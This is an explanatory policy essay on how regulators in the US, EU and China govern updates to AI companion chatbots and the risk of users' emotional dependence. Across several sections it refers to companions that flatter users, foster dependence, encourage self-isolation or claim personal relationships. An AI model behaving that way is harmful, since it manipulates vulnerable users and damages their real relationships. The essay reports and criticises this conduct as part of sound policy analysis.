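The FDA's approach can keep a product's rules fixed while the product changes. In the 2019 proposal that Feng and colleagues analysed, a manufacturer submits a list of the changes it expects to make and a protocol for checking them. Once the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can release those changes without another review. The proposal did not specify how the protocol should test an update, a gap that Feng and colleagues tried to fill. The FDA has since adopted the idea as the *predetermined change control plan*. These plans apply only to medical devices, so they would not normally cover a companion sold for company instead of treatment.

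The EU AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how the systems perform. A substantial change requires a new assessment unless the original one already covered it. But a system is not high-risk just because it offers company. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* explains that the Act's approach to emotion covers systems that recognise it from biometric data. A companion that infers a user's mood from their voice might count as high-risk, while one that only reads text usually would not.

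### China's rules cover adults

China's interim measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and provide ongoing emotional interaction to the public in China. They exclude customer service, study aids and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. This leaves some doubt about whether they cover general assistants, which many people use for company as well as work. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to reach providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

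The measures prohibit operators from pandering to users so much that users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Operators must also manage safety at every stage of a service's life, including upgrades, according to the full translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If an operator finds that a user is becoming too dependent, it must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from an AI. Operators must remind all users about the time after every two hours of continuous use.

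These reminders would do little for Dana. She already knows she is talking to a machine, and a 20-minute chat each night would never reach the two-hour limit. The measures also don't say how an operator should recognise dependence, so an operator that detects it poorly might warn very few users.

An operator must do a safety assessment and submit a report when it launches a companion, adds related features, or uses new technology that significantly changes the service. Reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users also triggers an assessment, as do certain security risks. The assessment must cover how long people use the service and how it handles emergencies, but the measures don't list changes in users' dependence or relationships as required topics.

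Provincial regulators review these reports once a year, so unless they step in sooner, an update could be in use for months before an official checks the assessment. It is also unclear whether retraining a companion to be slightly warmer would count as a significant change. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), although regulators can also order a service to stop.

### New York regulates what a companion may do

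Early US companion laws mostly rely on telling people that they are talking to a machine. New York's Article 47 requires operators to do this at the start of an interaction and every three hours during a long one, and to have a procedure for when users show signs of suicidal thoughts. *Are We Still Rational Actors?* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure is not enough because the risk builds up through the relationship itself. It calls for protections that continue for as long as a person uses the companion and help to correct mistakes.

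The state's new Article 48 goes much further, but only for users under 18. It prohibits 12 kinds of feature, including claims of a personal relationship, encouragement to self-isolate, and flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said several categories are broad or undefined, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). A developer might struggle to tell when ordinary friendliness becomes a violation.

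Article 48 would prevent a companion from using information about a minor's health or personal life that it learned in an earlier session, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). This would limit the spread of agreement through memory, but without an exception, it might also stop a companion from using a note that the user talked about suicide last week. California avoids this problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of memory.

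Other states are moving in the same direction. Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that laws taking effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027 extend to design and to features that maximise engagement. Colorado will require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with minors, and will ban rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting. Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors* (2026) reports that some bereaved parents opposed the bill because they thought it let technology companies regulate themselves.

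### California will require a review before major updates

California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Because this definition is based on capability, it could include a general assistant. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, according to Loring (2025) in *AI Regulatory Update*. That number doesn't measure dependence, and a rise in it could mean that more users are in distress, that the operator has got better at detecting distress, or that the companion has more users.

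Of these states' laws, Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, comes closest to regulating updates directly. Before releasing a new or substantially modified companion that children can use, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The operator must also describe how it evaluated each harm and, if it used only public benchmarks, explain why.

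The law also addresses the risk that safeguards can weaken over a long relationship. A companion's memory of past conversations must be off by default for children. For users aged 16 and over, an operator may turn it on by default only with controls that stop it from weakening the safeguards, such as limits on long conversations. Other defaults limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change them.

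Independent audits begin by January 2029 and then take place every two years. An operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification that its own risk assessment shows to be more dangerous for children. An operator that understates the risk of its update would therefore also avoid the extra audit. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, which probably include most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt from audits until 2032 but still have to do the risk assessments. Penalties for an intentional violation could be up to $15,000 per affected child, or $15 million for a thousand children.

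Children in California could have fewer protections for the first six months of 2027 unless operators keep the existing ones voluntarily. The Act removes SB 243's special duties for known minors, including break reminders every three hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements begin on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

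A series of small updates could also avoid the law's extra audits in two ways. First, an operator could make a companion warmer in twelve small steps, none of which materially changes it. Second, the law doesn't say which earlier version operators should compare an update with when deciding whether the risk to children has increased. If they use the latest one, each update could be slightly worse than the last without needing an extra audit. Regulators could prevent this by requiring operators to compare each update with every version released since the last audit, and by counting small changes together.
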